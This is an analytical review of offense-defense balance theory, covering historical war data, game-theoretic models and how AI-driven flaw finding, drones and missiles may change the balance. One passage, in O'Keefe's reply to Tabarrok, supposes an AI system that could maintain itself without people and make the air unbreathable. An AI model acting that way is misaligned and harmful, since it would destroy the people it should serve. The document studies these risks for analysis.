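Waltz had argued that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several, but his evidence came from only three periods, the Cold War and the years before each world war. Hopf (1991), in *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War*, compared Europe in 1495–1521, when several powers of similar strength competed, with 1521–1559, when two dominated. He found that Europe was about as unstable after 1521 as before. By his estimate, the offense-defense balance had not changed either, so he thought the balance explained the fighting better than the number of powers did. He defined the balance to include military technology, leaders' strategic beliefs, and how far captured resources add to the conqueror's strength.

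As Hopf acknowledged, this is better evidence against Waltz than for the effect of the balance on war. If neither the balance nor the amount of war changed, the case cannot show how a change in one would have affected the other. Many other things also stayed much the same in those years, including rule by hereditary monarchs.

The political scientist Manus Midlarsky offered a different explanation, which he and Hopf debated in Midlarsky and Hopf (1993), *Polarity and International Stability*. He argued that the number of powers affects war, but that the effect depends on the scarcity of what they compete for. He used this to explain both Hopf's result and the increase in conflict among several powers in the early seventeenth and early twentieth centuries. Hopf answered that the idea needed more work and might be compatible with his own. The two could fit together, since scarcity would make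 a conquest more valuable and the balance between attack and defence would determine how hard it was to achieve.

### Van Evera's test

Van Evera looked for cases in which the balance did change. His main case is Europe since the late eighteenth century, which he divided into eight periods. For each period, he rated whether military conditions and diplomacy favoured attackers or defenders, and combined the two ratings. He did the same for what leaders believed at the time. "Neither" in the table means conditions were in between, or favoured attackers in some ways and defenders in others.

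| Period | Military conditions favoured | Diplomacy favoured | Together they favoured | Leaders thought they favoured | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defenders | Neither | Neither | Neither | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attackers | Neither | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1816–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Neither | Attackers | Attackers | Attackers | Medium |
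| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Attackers | Defenders | Attackers | High |
| 1919–45 | Attackers | Attackers | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

There was least war in the three periods when leaders thought defenders had the advantage. The amount of war matches the real balance between attack and defence less closely, mainly because leaders before 1914 wrongly thought attackers had the advantage. Van Evera concludes that the real balance has a marked effect on war and that beliefs about it have a larger one.

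Van Evera estimated the ratings himself, knowing when the wars had happened. Fearon objected more specifically to the earlier version of the test in Van Evera's 1984 dissertation. He thought that diplomacy accounted for nearly all of the result, through Britain's willingness to oppose aggressors and Bismarck's alliances after 1870. Saying that such diplomacy prevents war is close to saying that war is less likely when states try to avoid it. States may form defensive alliances because they are content with what they have, or because new weapons have frightened them. In the second case, an advantage for attackers would lead to peace.

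Van Evera also rated leaders' beliefs about military conditions alone, which makes it possible to check how much diplomacy matters to the result. On that rating, leaders thought attackers had the advantage in 1792–1815 and 1890–1918, two of the three most warlike periods, so diplomacy does not explain the whole pattern. But he rated their military beliefs as in between for both 1856–71 and 1871–90, and those periods were very different. In the first, Prussia defeated Denmark, Austria and France in turn while the other powers mostly stood aside. In the second, Britain and Russia warned Germany in 1875 not to attack France again, and Bismarck went on to build his defensive alliances. Van Evera also attributes the change to diplomacy. This is a good explanation, but it is about statecraft, so it does little to support the claim that technology decides whether a divided world is safe.

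His other two cases are weaker, as he says himself. In China between 722 and 221 BCE, conscription, mass infantry and siege engines gradually made conquest easier. The number of independent states fell from two hundred to seven and then to one. War became almost constant, and armies that had once followed a code against killing the wounded massacred their prisoners. But historians know too little about Chinese politics in those centuries to rule out other causes. Over two centuries, the United States, protected by two oceans, has fought other great powers three times, in 1812, 1917 and 1941, while Van Evera counts an average of five such wars for Britain, France, Russia and Germany. But democracy or the lack of a great power next door might explain the difference.

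Van Evera also counted how often great powers have been destroyed, which bears more directly on whether a divided world can last. No great power has permanently lost its independence since 1789. Unprovoked aggressors have overrun a great power only twice, in 1870 and 1940, though Van Evera admits that the victim in both cases, France, helped to provoke the war of 1870. France recovered its independence each time with outside help. He counts six cases in which a great power's own aggression led to its conquest. Small states have fared much worse, so this record shows only how well strong powers survive among other strong powers.

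### Judging the balance by how wars went

Like the sceptics, Fearon doubted that the balance between attack and defence across a whole continent could be measured from its weapons, so he suggested looking at how wars turned out. If wars between well-matched opponents are long, with few decisive battles and small changes of territory, defenders have the advantage. If they are short and settled by one or two battles, attackers have the advantage.

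A war is good evidence about the balance only if the opponents are well matched, because a much stronger attacker can win easily even when the balance doesn't favour attack. Most writers say tanks favoured attackers in the 1930s, but Germany had worked out how to use them and its victims hadn't. During the Cold War, when both sides understood tanks, analysts commonly thought defenders had the advantage in central Europe. In Fearon's view, the German victories of 1940 may reflect a change in who was stronger rather than a change in the balance.

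He then compared 1648–1789 with 1815–1913, using Jack Levy's catalogue of wars involving great powers.

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power | 32 (0.22 a year) | 18 (0.18 a year) |
| Wars with great powers on both sides | 20 (0.14 a year) | 4 (0.04 a year) |
| Average length of a war involving a great power | 5.3 years | 1.0 year |
| Average battle deaths among the great powers in such a war | 152,000 | 39,000 |
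| Median battle deaths among the great powers in such a war | 23,500 | 5,800 |

The earlier wars were mostly sieges. Engineers such as Vauban, who served Louis XIV, had built fortresses that could withstand artillery, and an invader who marched past one left his supplies exposed. Many soldiers were mercenaries or had been forced into service, so they might desert if commanders let them look for food unguarded. Frederick the Great wrote that the most a prince could hope for was "some small city on the frontier" or land that would not repay the cost of taking it. After the French Revolution, armies became larger, more loyal and faster, and a few battles could decide a war.

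By Fearon's measure, attackers had a greater advantage in the nineteenth century, yet war was rarer, which is the opposite of what Jervis and Van Evera would predict. Great powers fought one another less than a third as often. Battle deaths among them fell from about 34,000 a year to about 7,000, although Europe's population had grown.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall in the number of wars. If wars between great powers had been equally likely in every year and independent of one another, the chance of four or fewer of the 24 falling in the later period would have been about 1%. But the comparison also leaves out the wars of 1792–1815 and everything after 1913, which Fearon treats as turning points. He says that including them would not change the pattern. He seems to be right about frequency, since great powers fought one another only ten times between 1815 and 1995. But including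 them would greatly change the pattern in deaths, because the five great-power wars of the twentieth century were far deadlier, killing an average of 4.3 million soldiers each.

Fearon and Van Evera also disagree about the years from 1815 to the 1850s, which were exceptionally peaceful. Van Evera says defenders had regained the advantage because conservative governments had given up mass armies, which they associated with revolution. Fearon replies that everyone still knew how to raise such an army, and that the first state to do so could easily have beaten its neighbours' small forces. This period therefore supports either theory, depending on whether one counts the armies states had or the armies they could have raised.

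Fearon admits a further limitation of his measure. An invention that makes battles more decisive for whichever side is stronger will shorten wars even if it gives attackers no special help. He may have shown that decisive wars are rarer, which is slightly different from showing that war is rarer when attack is easier.

### War as a gamble for rulers

Decisive war might be rarer because it is more dangerous for the people who start it. An eighteenth-century king could fight for years over frontier towns without much risk of losing his throne. After Napoleon, a ruler who lost one or two battles might find an enemy army in his capital.

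Fearon illustrates this with two states dividing a region. Each cares more about keeping its last piece of territory than about gaining an extra piece when it already has a lot, so he sets the value of holding a share *x* at √*x*. If a war is equally likely to give either side the whole region, the expected value of fighting is 0.5, the same as holding a quarter of the region for certain. Both states would therefore prefer any settlement that left each with at least a quarter.

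Now suppose that the war might also end in a stalemate that leaves each side with half, and that all three outcomes are equally likely. The expected value of fighting rises to (1 + 0 + √0.5)/3, or about 0.57, which is worth the same as a certain 32 per cent of the region. Each state therefore demands at least that much to stay at peace, and the range of settlements that both prefer to war shrinks from half of the region to about a third. On this reasoning, the possibility of a stalemate makes peace harder to negotiate because it makes war less risky and so more attractive.

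An advantage for attackers can also make fighting more attractive, because it may increase the reward for striking first and lead to shorter wars, which cost less. Fearon claims only that the greater risk is one effect among several, and that theorists had overlooked it.

The fate of losing rulers fits his explanation. Between 1648 and the French Revolution, no great power's monarch lost the throne after a war, and the main penalty for defeat was debt. Later losers often faced occupation, revolt or removal, as France did in 1871, Russia in 1905 and Germany after both world wars. Fearon cites a study by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and two colleagues, covering 1815–1975, which found that 29.5 per cent of governments that lost a war fell violently during it or within three years. The figure was 44 per cent for losing governments that had started the war.

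He also reports that great powers won slightly more than half of the wars they started before 1800, but 74 per cent of those they started in the nineteenth century. Fearon infers that rulers had become more careful about which wars to start. The higher win rate is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because attackers would also have won more often if attacking had become easier.

Van Evera objected that rulers seldom gave this reason themselves. Fearon's explanation is also partly political. After the Revolution, monarchs had to justify war and its results to their subjects, and defeat strengthened anyone who wanted to reform or replace them. This change came at about the same time as the mass army, so comparing the periods before and after cannot separate their effects. A third reason for the peace, according to the historian Paul Schroeder, is that the settlement of 1815 resolved many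 of the disputes that had kept eighteenth-century Europe at war.

Britain's record supports either side, depending on which wars one counts. Van Evera points out that Britain, protected by the Channel, started no major European war on its own, though he partly blames it for the Crimean War. Fearon also counts wars outside Europe, and finds Britain near the top since 1815, with 19 wars to France's 22. Germany, with the most exposed borders of Europe's major powers, fought fewer than half as many as either. Fearon thinks Britain could fight so often because none of these wars put London at risk. A strong defence may well make a state less afraid of its equals, but it also leaves that state freer to attack people who cannot hit back.

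### Neighbours and nuclear weapons

Fearon found two patterns that support the usual theory. The clearer one is that states mostly fight their neighbours. Of 67 wars between states since 1815, 59 were between countries that shared a border or had less than 150 miles of water between them. Distance makes attack harder, so one would expect this pattern if wars were more likely when attack was easier. However, neighbours also have more to quarrel about, and Fearon thinks distance is only part of the explanation. The other pattern is that European states fought more wars overseas as transport improved between the sixteenth century and 1900.

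Fearon's other example is the nuclear peace. Since 1945 the great powers have fought one another on a large scale only in Korea. The usual theory and his own agree here, because nuclear weapons make conquest much harder and any war between nuclear powers carries some risk of total destruction, even if it begins far from either homeland.

Great-power war was already becoming rarer before nuclear weapons. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, finds an average of one such war a decade over the past five centuries, with the frequency declining. Fearon counts about 18 wars a century between the strongest states before 1800 and about five a century afterwards. At a steady five a century, the chance of no such war in the 73 years since the Korean armistice would be about 3 per cent, so the long peace looks unusual even compared with the calmer period after Napoleon. But if the rate was still falling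 for other reasons, the peace is less surprising and nuclear weapons explain less of it.

Fearon considers whether the balance matters only at its extremes. Oceans and nuclear weapons might favour defenders enough to affect how often states fight, while the difference between a musket and a rifle would matter less than diplomacy or how content states are with their position. He thinks this is partly right, and it would explain why his own comparison found the opposite of what the theory predicts.

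### When neither side has a large advantage

A count of wars leaves out the cost of preparing for them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Daniel Bressler, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model both war and arms spending between two equally rich states. In each round, each state chooses how much to spend on arms, sees what the other has bought, and decides whether to attack. War eliminates the loser for good, while the winner takes everything and never has to buy arms again.

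If the two sides have equal forces, the attacker has a 25 per cent chance of winning when the balance is 3:1 in the defender's favour, 50 per cent at 1:1 and 75 per cent at 1:3. When defence is much cheaper than attack, a small army can deter the other side, so both states can spend nearly all their money on other things. As attack gets cheaper, each needs a larger army to keep the peace. Beyond some point neither state can afford a large enough army, and they fight.

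So far the model's results match the usual theory, but once war is certain, a further shift towards attackers makes the states better off. First, extra arms make the most difference when neither attack nor defence has an advantage. An attacker who adds 10 per cent to an equal force raises its chance of winning from 50 to 52.4 per cent at 1:1, but only from 90.9 to 91.7 per cent at 1:10, where states therefore have less reason to spend heavily. Second, wars end sooner. In the model, a war is a series of operations, any of which may end in stalemate, and an average war is assumed to take four operations at 3:1, two at 1:1 and about one and a third at 1:3.

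Together these effects produce the paper's U-shaped curve, in which states fare worst in the middle. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe use Napoleon's campaigns to illustrate the right-hand side of the curve, where attack is far easier. In the rich farmland of central Europe, his soldiers could live off the land and move quickly. He invaded Austria in 1805 with 210,000 men and took Vienna in just over two months. The next year he invaded Prussia with 160,000 and reached Berlin in 19 days. Russia was poorer and much larger, which helped the defenders, so he spent half a year preparing an army of 685,000. Most of them died, deserted or became prisoners.

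The improvement on the right of the curve is of little use to anyone who wants many powers to survive, because much of it comes from conquest, which leaves a single state with nobody to arm against. The model adds up the welfare of states, so a state that disappears counts as zero while the victor's gains count in full. As the paper acknowledges, the model leaves out personal liberty and the danger of living under a bad ruler with no rivals.

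The model also differs from Fearon's account on how likely war is when attack is easy. Both predict short, decisive wars, but the model predicts that they become certain, while Fearon found that they became rarer. They differ because they treat risk differently. The states in the model care only about their average result, so an even chance of total victory or destruction does not deter them. Fearon's rulers would give up a good deal to avoid that gamble. Real governments are probably more like Fearon's rulers, at least when their own survival is at stake.

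In the model, the balance stops mattering when war is so destructive that even a state certain of victory would end up worse off. Neither state then attacks, however easy attacking is. The paper suggests that this may now be true for many countries that have nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector. It also notes that the model does not account for accidents, or for the dangerous period in which a new nuclear power cannot yet retaliate reliably.

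### Six centuries of deaths

In 2023 Maxwell Tabarrok used a much simpler measure to argue that worries about AI and the offense-defense balance are exaggerated. He used estimates of the share of the world's people killed in conflict each year from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies greatly from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, although weapons changed from swords to nuclear missiles. He concluded that even revolutionary technologies have not shifted the balance much, and that anyone who expects AI to do so needs strong evidence. His tentative explanation was that an invader must also defend what it has taken, so an invention that makes invasion easier also makes the invader's gains less secure.

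Cullen O'Keefe replied in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that deaths do not measure the balance. The theory predicts more wars when attackers have the advantage and longer wars when defenders do, and long wars can kill more people. The First World War, in which defenders had an enormous advantage, is one of the peaks on Tabarrok's graph. Two large changes in the balance could therefore leave the death rate unchanged. O'Keefe thought changes in territory would be a better guide, and gave the example that just four countries now control about 30 per cent of the world's land.

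Even if attack and defence do balance on average over the long run, a temporary advantage can be enough to destroy a society before the balance recovers. O'Keefe adds that Tabarrok's explanation may fail for AI. A human attacker has to worry that rivals will copy its weapon, but an AI system that could maintain itself without people might make the air unbreathable and have little to fear from the same attack in return.

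Although the average shows no trend, the deadliest conflicts have become more frequent. According to O'Keefe, conflicts that killed more than 100 people in every 100,000 never occurred before 1600 in these data, but happened several times a century afterwards. He reads this as a sign that weapons have become more destructive, which he distinguishes from their favouring attackers. One reader suggested instead that wars in 1600 may have been just as terrible for the people in them, but that far more countries were fighting at the same time by 1914. By that reader's figure, the English Civil War killed roughly 4.5 per cent of the population, yet it barely affected the world's death rate because the rest of the world was not involved.

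If the reader is right, part of the danger comes from how closely the world's powers are connected. Political division once limited the damage from a war because most states stayed out of it. Alliances and long-range weapons have weakened that protection without necessarily making it easier to conquer a neighbour.

### Weapons that destroy without conquering

Nearly all of this evidence is about conquest. Fearon judged the balance between attack and defence by decisive battles and changes of territory, and Van Evera by how easily an aggressor could take and hold a country. Neither method would show an advantage for someone who released an engineered disease, however many people died.

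History also contains no event of the kind Bostrom fears. O'Keefe estimates that the worst past conflicts killed barely more than 1 per cent of humanity, while Bostrom's definition of devastation begins at 15 per cent. For most of the past six centuries nobody could have killed that many people, so those years provide very little evidence of how people would behave once they could.

Fearon's method also misses short-lived dangers, because it has to average over about half a century. A decade has too few wars to judge the balance by. If, for two years, a new technology let one power disarm all the others, the method could not detect the change until it was far too late.

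Fearon's explanation for the peace of the nineteenth century applies to some destructive weapons. Rulers who fear losing a capital to an invading army should fear losing it to a missile at least as much. A reader of O'Keefe's essay observed that people can already make the planet unfit for civilisation, and that the only defence so far has been to persuade them not to. This has worked among governments since 1945, though luck may have helped. But the history of wars between states provides almost no evidence about how often a small group with no country to lose would try to cause mass death.

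## How the balance changes as both sides invest more

Theorists in this field usually give a whole period of history a single balance between attack and defence, as Van Evera and Fearon did. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the balance can also shift within a period just because both sides spend more. Lynn-Jones imagined a case where an attacker needs $250 million to beat a defender with $100 million. If the defender had $200 million, the attacker might need much more or much less than the $500 million that the same ratio would imply.

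For example, a wall that covers a whole border is worth far more than twice as much as one that covers half of it, because attackers can go round the shorter wall. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German plan of 1940 exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defenders would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

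### Two measures of the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe start from a contest success function, a tool that economists use to study competition. For any pair of investments, it gives the success that the attacker can expect:

E[S] = F(A, D)

*A* is the attacker's investment, *D* is the defender's, and E[S] is the attacker's average success. Success might be measured as the area of land captured, or as 1 for a victory and 0 for a defeat. Investment might be in dollars, soldiers or hours of work.

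Two measures summarise this function. *Ratio-for-success* compares the defender's investment with the least that the attacker must invest to achieve a given level of success. *Success-from-a-ratio* is the success the attacker can expect at a given ratio between the two investments, for instance when they are equal. Both measures can change as *D* grows. Lynn-Jones's definition does not allow for such a change: if $3 million of attack is just enough to overcome $1 million of defence, then $6 million must be just enough to overcome $2 million.

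Ratio-for-success is the defender's investment divided by the attacker's, *D*/*A*, so a higher number means an easier attack. Balances are usually given with the attacker's investment first, as they are below, so a balance of 3:1 is a ratio-for-success of one third.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's main finding is that in some important kinds of conflict, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

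### Searching for software flaws

One of their two main examples is the search for zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows of and the defender does not. The defender here is everyone who wants the software repaired. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. The two sides search independently, so they find the same flaw only by chance, and nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. The expected number of zero-days is then

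S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. The table shows what happens with ten flaws when both sides make the same effort.

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has missed | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
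| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they seldom find the same flaws, so more searching mostly gives the attacker more flaws to use. The attacker has the most zero-days when each side finds half the flaws. Beyond that point, the defender finds so many that the attacker can use fewer of its own discoveries, and once the defender has found all ten, the attacker can use none of them.

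The ratio of costs follows the same path. To find one zero-day on average, an attacker must spend about 1.1 units against a defender who spends 1, a balance of 10:9. Against a defender who spends 5 units, the attacker needs only 2, so the balance is 2:5 and strongly favours attack. Against 9 units, the attacker needs 10, and the balance is back to 10:9. If the defender spends more than 9 units, the attacker cannot find one zero-day on average, however much it searches.

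The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders gain little by finding flaws, because attackers will rarely have found the same ones. In the model, if a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds ten, the attacker has 9.9 zero-days, compared with ten if the defender had not searched. The model therefore supports Rescorla's conclusion at low levels of effort, but not when the defender can find most of the flaws.

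The model also assumes that the attacker's effort grows with the defender's. If the attacker stays at 1 unit, it gets 0.9 zero-days when the defender uses 1 unit, 0.5 when the defender uses 5, and none when the defender uses 10. The early stage that favours attackers therefore comes from both sides' effort growing together, as when anyone can buy a better search tool. A government that raises its security budget against a poor attacker does not go through this stage.

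### Breaking through a front

Military writers had noticed the same pattern in land war. In 1960 the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart argued that a defender needs a certain number of troops for each mile of front, because otherwise an attacker can concentrate on the gaps. A 1991 model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen variables, also predicts that enlarging both armies helps the attacker when they are small and the defender when they are large.

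Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a front with ten points where an attack might come. The defender cannot tell which points the attacker will choose, so the defender's best plan is to spread the army evenly. The attacker's best plan is to send the largest force that can usefully fight in one place to as many points as possible. Any extra soldiers would get in one another's way and make an easier target for artillery. The attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through there, and loses two soldiers for each defender. If the largest force that can usefully fight at one point counts as one unit, equal armies give these results:

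| Size of each army | Points attacked | Defenders at each point | Attackers through at each point | Attackers through in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The limit on crowding eventually saves the defender. Without it, the attacker could send the whole army to one point, where it would meet only a tenth of the defenders. Four fifths of the attacking army would get through whatever its size, so more attackers would get through as both armies grew.

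The Normandy landings of 1944 fit the part of the model where armies are small. The Allies' long deception campaign about where they would land made the Germans spread their forces along the coast. The Allies far outnumbered the defenders on the beaches they chose, but they suffered several times as many casualties, and Sword Beach became congested. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that if both sides had been much stronger, the Germans could have defended every likely beach more comfortably.

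This means an arms race may leave both sides safer. In the invasion model, two neighbours who both enlarge their armies from 2 to 5 can no longer invade each other. If they then agreed to cut their armies back to 2, invasion would become possible again. A treaty that cut both armies equally might therefore make both countries less safe unless it also banned the weapons an invader needs most.

Real fronts are more complicated than this one, because some points are easier to hold than others and reserves can move toward the fighting. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the basic pattern remains when they allow for reinforcements and more realistic losses, and Biddle's much more detailed model shows it too.

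### What produces the pattern

In both models, a defender has many openings to cover and the attacker looks for one that the defender has neglected. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce OD-scaling:

1. **Local defence superiority.** A defender who covers an opening as fully as possible makes an attack there almost useless.
2. **Defensive saturation.** With enough investment, the defender covers every opening that fully.
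3. **Gap exploitation.** At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to have much better coverage of at least one opening than the defender, and can do real damage there.
4. **Aggregative success.** The whole attack achieves almost nothing if it fails at every opening, but achieves something significant if it succeeds at even one.

The third and fourth conditions explain why attackers do well early on, and the others explain why they eventually fail. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a conflict that lacks one of them might still follow the pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to later work, and biologists are better placed than modellers to judge whether disease meets the conditions.

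The second condition is harder to meet because it requires that there be few enough openings for the defender to cover them all, and that defences not interfere with one another as more are added.

### Missiles and drone swarms

Missile defence probably fails that test. Suppose an attacker fires *A* missiles at a warship and the ship fires *D* interceptors, shared equally among them. Each interceptor has a probability *P* of destroying its missile, and a missile that survives has a probability *Q* of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is

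S = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

With 10 missiles, 20 interceptors, *P* at 50 per cent and *Q* at 80 per cent, two missiles hit on average. Doubling both missiles and interceptors always doubles the average number of hits, in this case to four, because each missile still faces the same number of interceptors and the same share gets through.

To hold the average at two hits against 20 missiles, the ship would need 60 interceptors, three times as many as before. Against 40 missiles it would need 160. The defender has to add interceptors faster than the attacker adds missiles to stay as safe as it was, because each missile must be less likely to get through, and that takes more interceptors per missile.

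The formula would stop applying if the ship could fill the sky around it with interceptors, leaving no path open. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could, since interceptors would start to interfere with one another and hit friendly forces. A ship also has limited room to store and launch them. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect growing missile numbers to help only the attacker, at least for a single target such as this ship. Actual national missile defences raise other problems, such as decoys and the fear of retaliation.

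The effect of larger drone swarms is harder to predict. In one scenario, an attacker sends millions of drones at an aircraft carrier and its escorts, which would have to use up their ammunition on machines that cost far less than a warship. At first, larger swarms would probably help the attacker for the same reason that more missiles do. But defending drones can hover in place, coordinate their movements and attack several enemies one after another, which an interceptor missile cannot do. A large enough defending swarm might therefore fill the airspace around the target in a way that missiles could not. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain. It also matters only if drones do most of the defending, and guns may turn out to be better at stopping the attacking drones.

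### Why AI makes quantity matter more

Technology can change the balance in three ways. It can create a new form of conflict, as computer networks did. It can change how an existing form works, so that the same two armies get a different result, as machine guns and barbed wire did for invasions. Or it can increase the amount each side brings to the contest, by making countries richer or weapons cheaper.

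Theorists have paid much less attention to the last of these, perhaps because they mostly studied invasions, and inventions do not multiply soldiers as they can multiply software. A program that finds flaws can run on a thousand computers as easily as on one, and it costs less to run as computing gets cheaper. Factories may also be able to make small drones in enormous numbers. The drone analyst Paul Scharre has suggested that armies might one day use billions.

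In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, a later article for a general audience, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) add that changes in quantity are easier to forecast than changes in kind, a distinction they take from Samuel Huntington's work on arms races. The first dreadnought battleships were a new kind of force, while the race between Britain and Germany to build more of them was a change in quantity. Armies and navies learn to use a new kind of weapon partly by trial and error in war, so nobody can fully predict its effects. Someone who already knows how a weapon works has a better chance of predicting what more of it will do.

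In the short run, AI could favour either attackers or defenders. More powerful tools for finding software flaws amount to more effort on both sides, which at first favours attackers. If the tools also lead both sides to the same flaws, that favours defenders and might cancel the attackers' early gains. In the long run, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win the contest over software flaws decisively if they can find the great majority of flaws faster than programmers create new ones.

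In the long run, defenders may also lose an advantage they now rely on. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) observes that those with the best AI can often use it to counter people with weaker systems, but that the gap closes as a field approaches the limit of what anyone can do. Safety in that field then depends on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence. If everyone can find every software flaw at that limit, defenders should do well, provided they repair what they find. The paper gives a worrying example in which a better protein predictor cannot easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a slightly worse one. In that case, the better AI does little to help the defender even before the field reaches its limit.

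### Flaws that never run out

The optimistic half of the software model depends on the number of flaws being fixed. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) describes the rate of discovery after *t* weeks as *C* × *t*^(−α), where *C* is roughly the initial rate and a larger α means the rate falls faster. The total number of discoveries approaches a limit if α is above 1, but grows without limit if α is below 1.

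In the studies Lohn and Jackson cite, α is between 2 and 4 for simple automated testing, which feeds a program random variations of its usual input, and about 0.4 for groups of people competing for rewards. By their figures, such a group would find about 100 flaws in a typical program in the first year and more than 400 within ten years. The automated tester would find nearly everything it would ever find within a few months. They note that the number of flaws in a program can't be infinite, but the human searchers showed no sign of running out of flaws to find.

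A large number of flaws would not contradict Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but it would make the early stage much longer and worse. In the model, when both sides invest equally, the number of zero-days peaks at a quarter of the number of flaws. With ten flaws, the peak is 2.5 zero-days at 5 units of effort, compared with 250 zero-days at 500 units for 1,000 flaws.

After using AI to search its Firefox browser for flaws, Mozilla said in *The zero-days are numbered* that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could soon find them all. It had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, and it thinks this is because people design software like Firefox in parts that they can understand. Mozilla also warned that this might change if AI writes more of the code, because complexity could then grow at least as fast as the ability to find flaws.

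New code adds flaws, and so do some repairs. Suppose programmers add ten flaws a month, and defenders find and repair half of all flaws each month. The number left after each month's repairs settles at about ten. If defenders repair 90 per cent a month, it settles at about one. Defenders can therefore do very well without ever reaching zero, but attackers could still use a single remaining flaw. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove a related result about attacks on AI systems. If the number of possible attacks is finite, defenders will eventually cover all of them, as long as they keep finding new ones and the repairs work and last. If the number grows without limit, defenders can eventually cover each particular attack and still never be safe from all attacks at once.

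Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, argues that no tool can check a whole system perfectly, because a program never captures exactly what people want from it and modern programs depend on other programs whose owners do not share the code. Even perfect code would not stop every cyberattack. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects attackers who can no longer find flaws to trick users or steal their passwords. A defender who has dealt with every flaw in a program has therefore covered only some of the openings that Garfinkel and Dafoe's second condition requires them to cover.

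### Repairs that come late

The software model assumes that a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it, and this assumption matters more than it seems. If the defender repairs only some of the flaws it finds, then with ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker can expect to have this many usable flaws.

| Effort on each side | Defender repairs all it finds | Defender repairs nine in ten | Defender repairs half |
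|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.24 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

If defenders fix only half of the flaws they find, more searching helps the attacker however much both sides invest, instead of eventually favouring defenders. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that in 2026 AI systems have been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them.

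Most of the delay in fixing software flaws comes after someone has written the repair. Lohn and Jackson estimate that about half of the affected machines get a repair within 100 days. For the minority of flaws that become public before a repair exists, they combined this estimate with data on how fast attackers learn to use a flaw. They calculate that the share of machines open to attack rises to 41 per cent after 55 days and is still 8.5 per cent after a year. In their model, writing repairs instantly would make little difference, while installing them five times faster would help a great deal.

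Publishing a repair also tells attackers that the flaw exists. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a think tank's analysis of AI and hacking, points out that attackers can then target any system whose owner has not yet installed the repair. Hospitals and public utilities are often slow to install repairs because doing so is disruptive. Until they do, a defender's discovery may help attackers who had not found the flaw themselves. Some machines will never get the repair, because nobody maintains their software or it cannot accept updates, and Schneier expects attackers to concentrate on these.

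Defenders who barely invest fare even worse in the model. If the defender stays at 1 unit while the attacker goes from 1 to 10, the expected number of zero-days rises from 0.9 to 9. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that many companies are in roughly this position. They spend little on security because they have not been worth attacking, but that will change as attacks get cheaper. Large technology companies could reach the safe end of the curve while most of their customers still invest little.

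### Finding the same flaws

If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than the basic model predicts. Suppose each side finds five flaws out of ten. If their searches are independent, the attacker has an expected 2.5 zero-days. If only six of the ten flaws are easy enough for either side to find, that number falls to about 0.8.

There is little evidence on whether AI tools overlap this much. Markovic (2026), in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*, reports figures from a security company that suggest the tools overlap very little, although some of the disagreement could come from false alarms. If the overlap is that low, defenders would be close to the basic model, where they need to search much more before the attacker's discoveries start to lose value.

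Overlap also stops helping if one side gets a better tool. Suppose the defender's AI can find only the six easy flaws and has found them all. Running it for longer won't find any more, and an attacker whose AI can find all ten has four zero-days. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) argued that security now comes down to spending more on the search than the attacker does. It relied on British government tests in which AI models kept making progress on a simulated attack as testers spent more, up to about $12,500 an attempt for the best model. The programmer antirez replied that a given model eventually stops producing new lines of reasoning. When he tried weaker models on a subtle flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, they identified the separate mistakes behind it but not how they combined. He concluded that better models, and earlier access to them, would matter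 more than the amount of computing.

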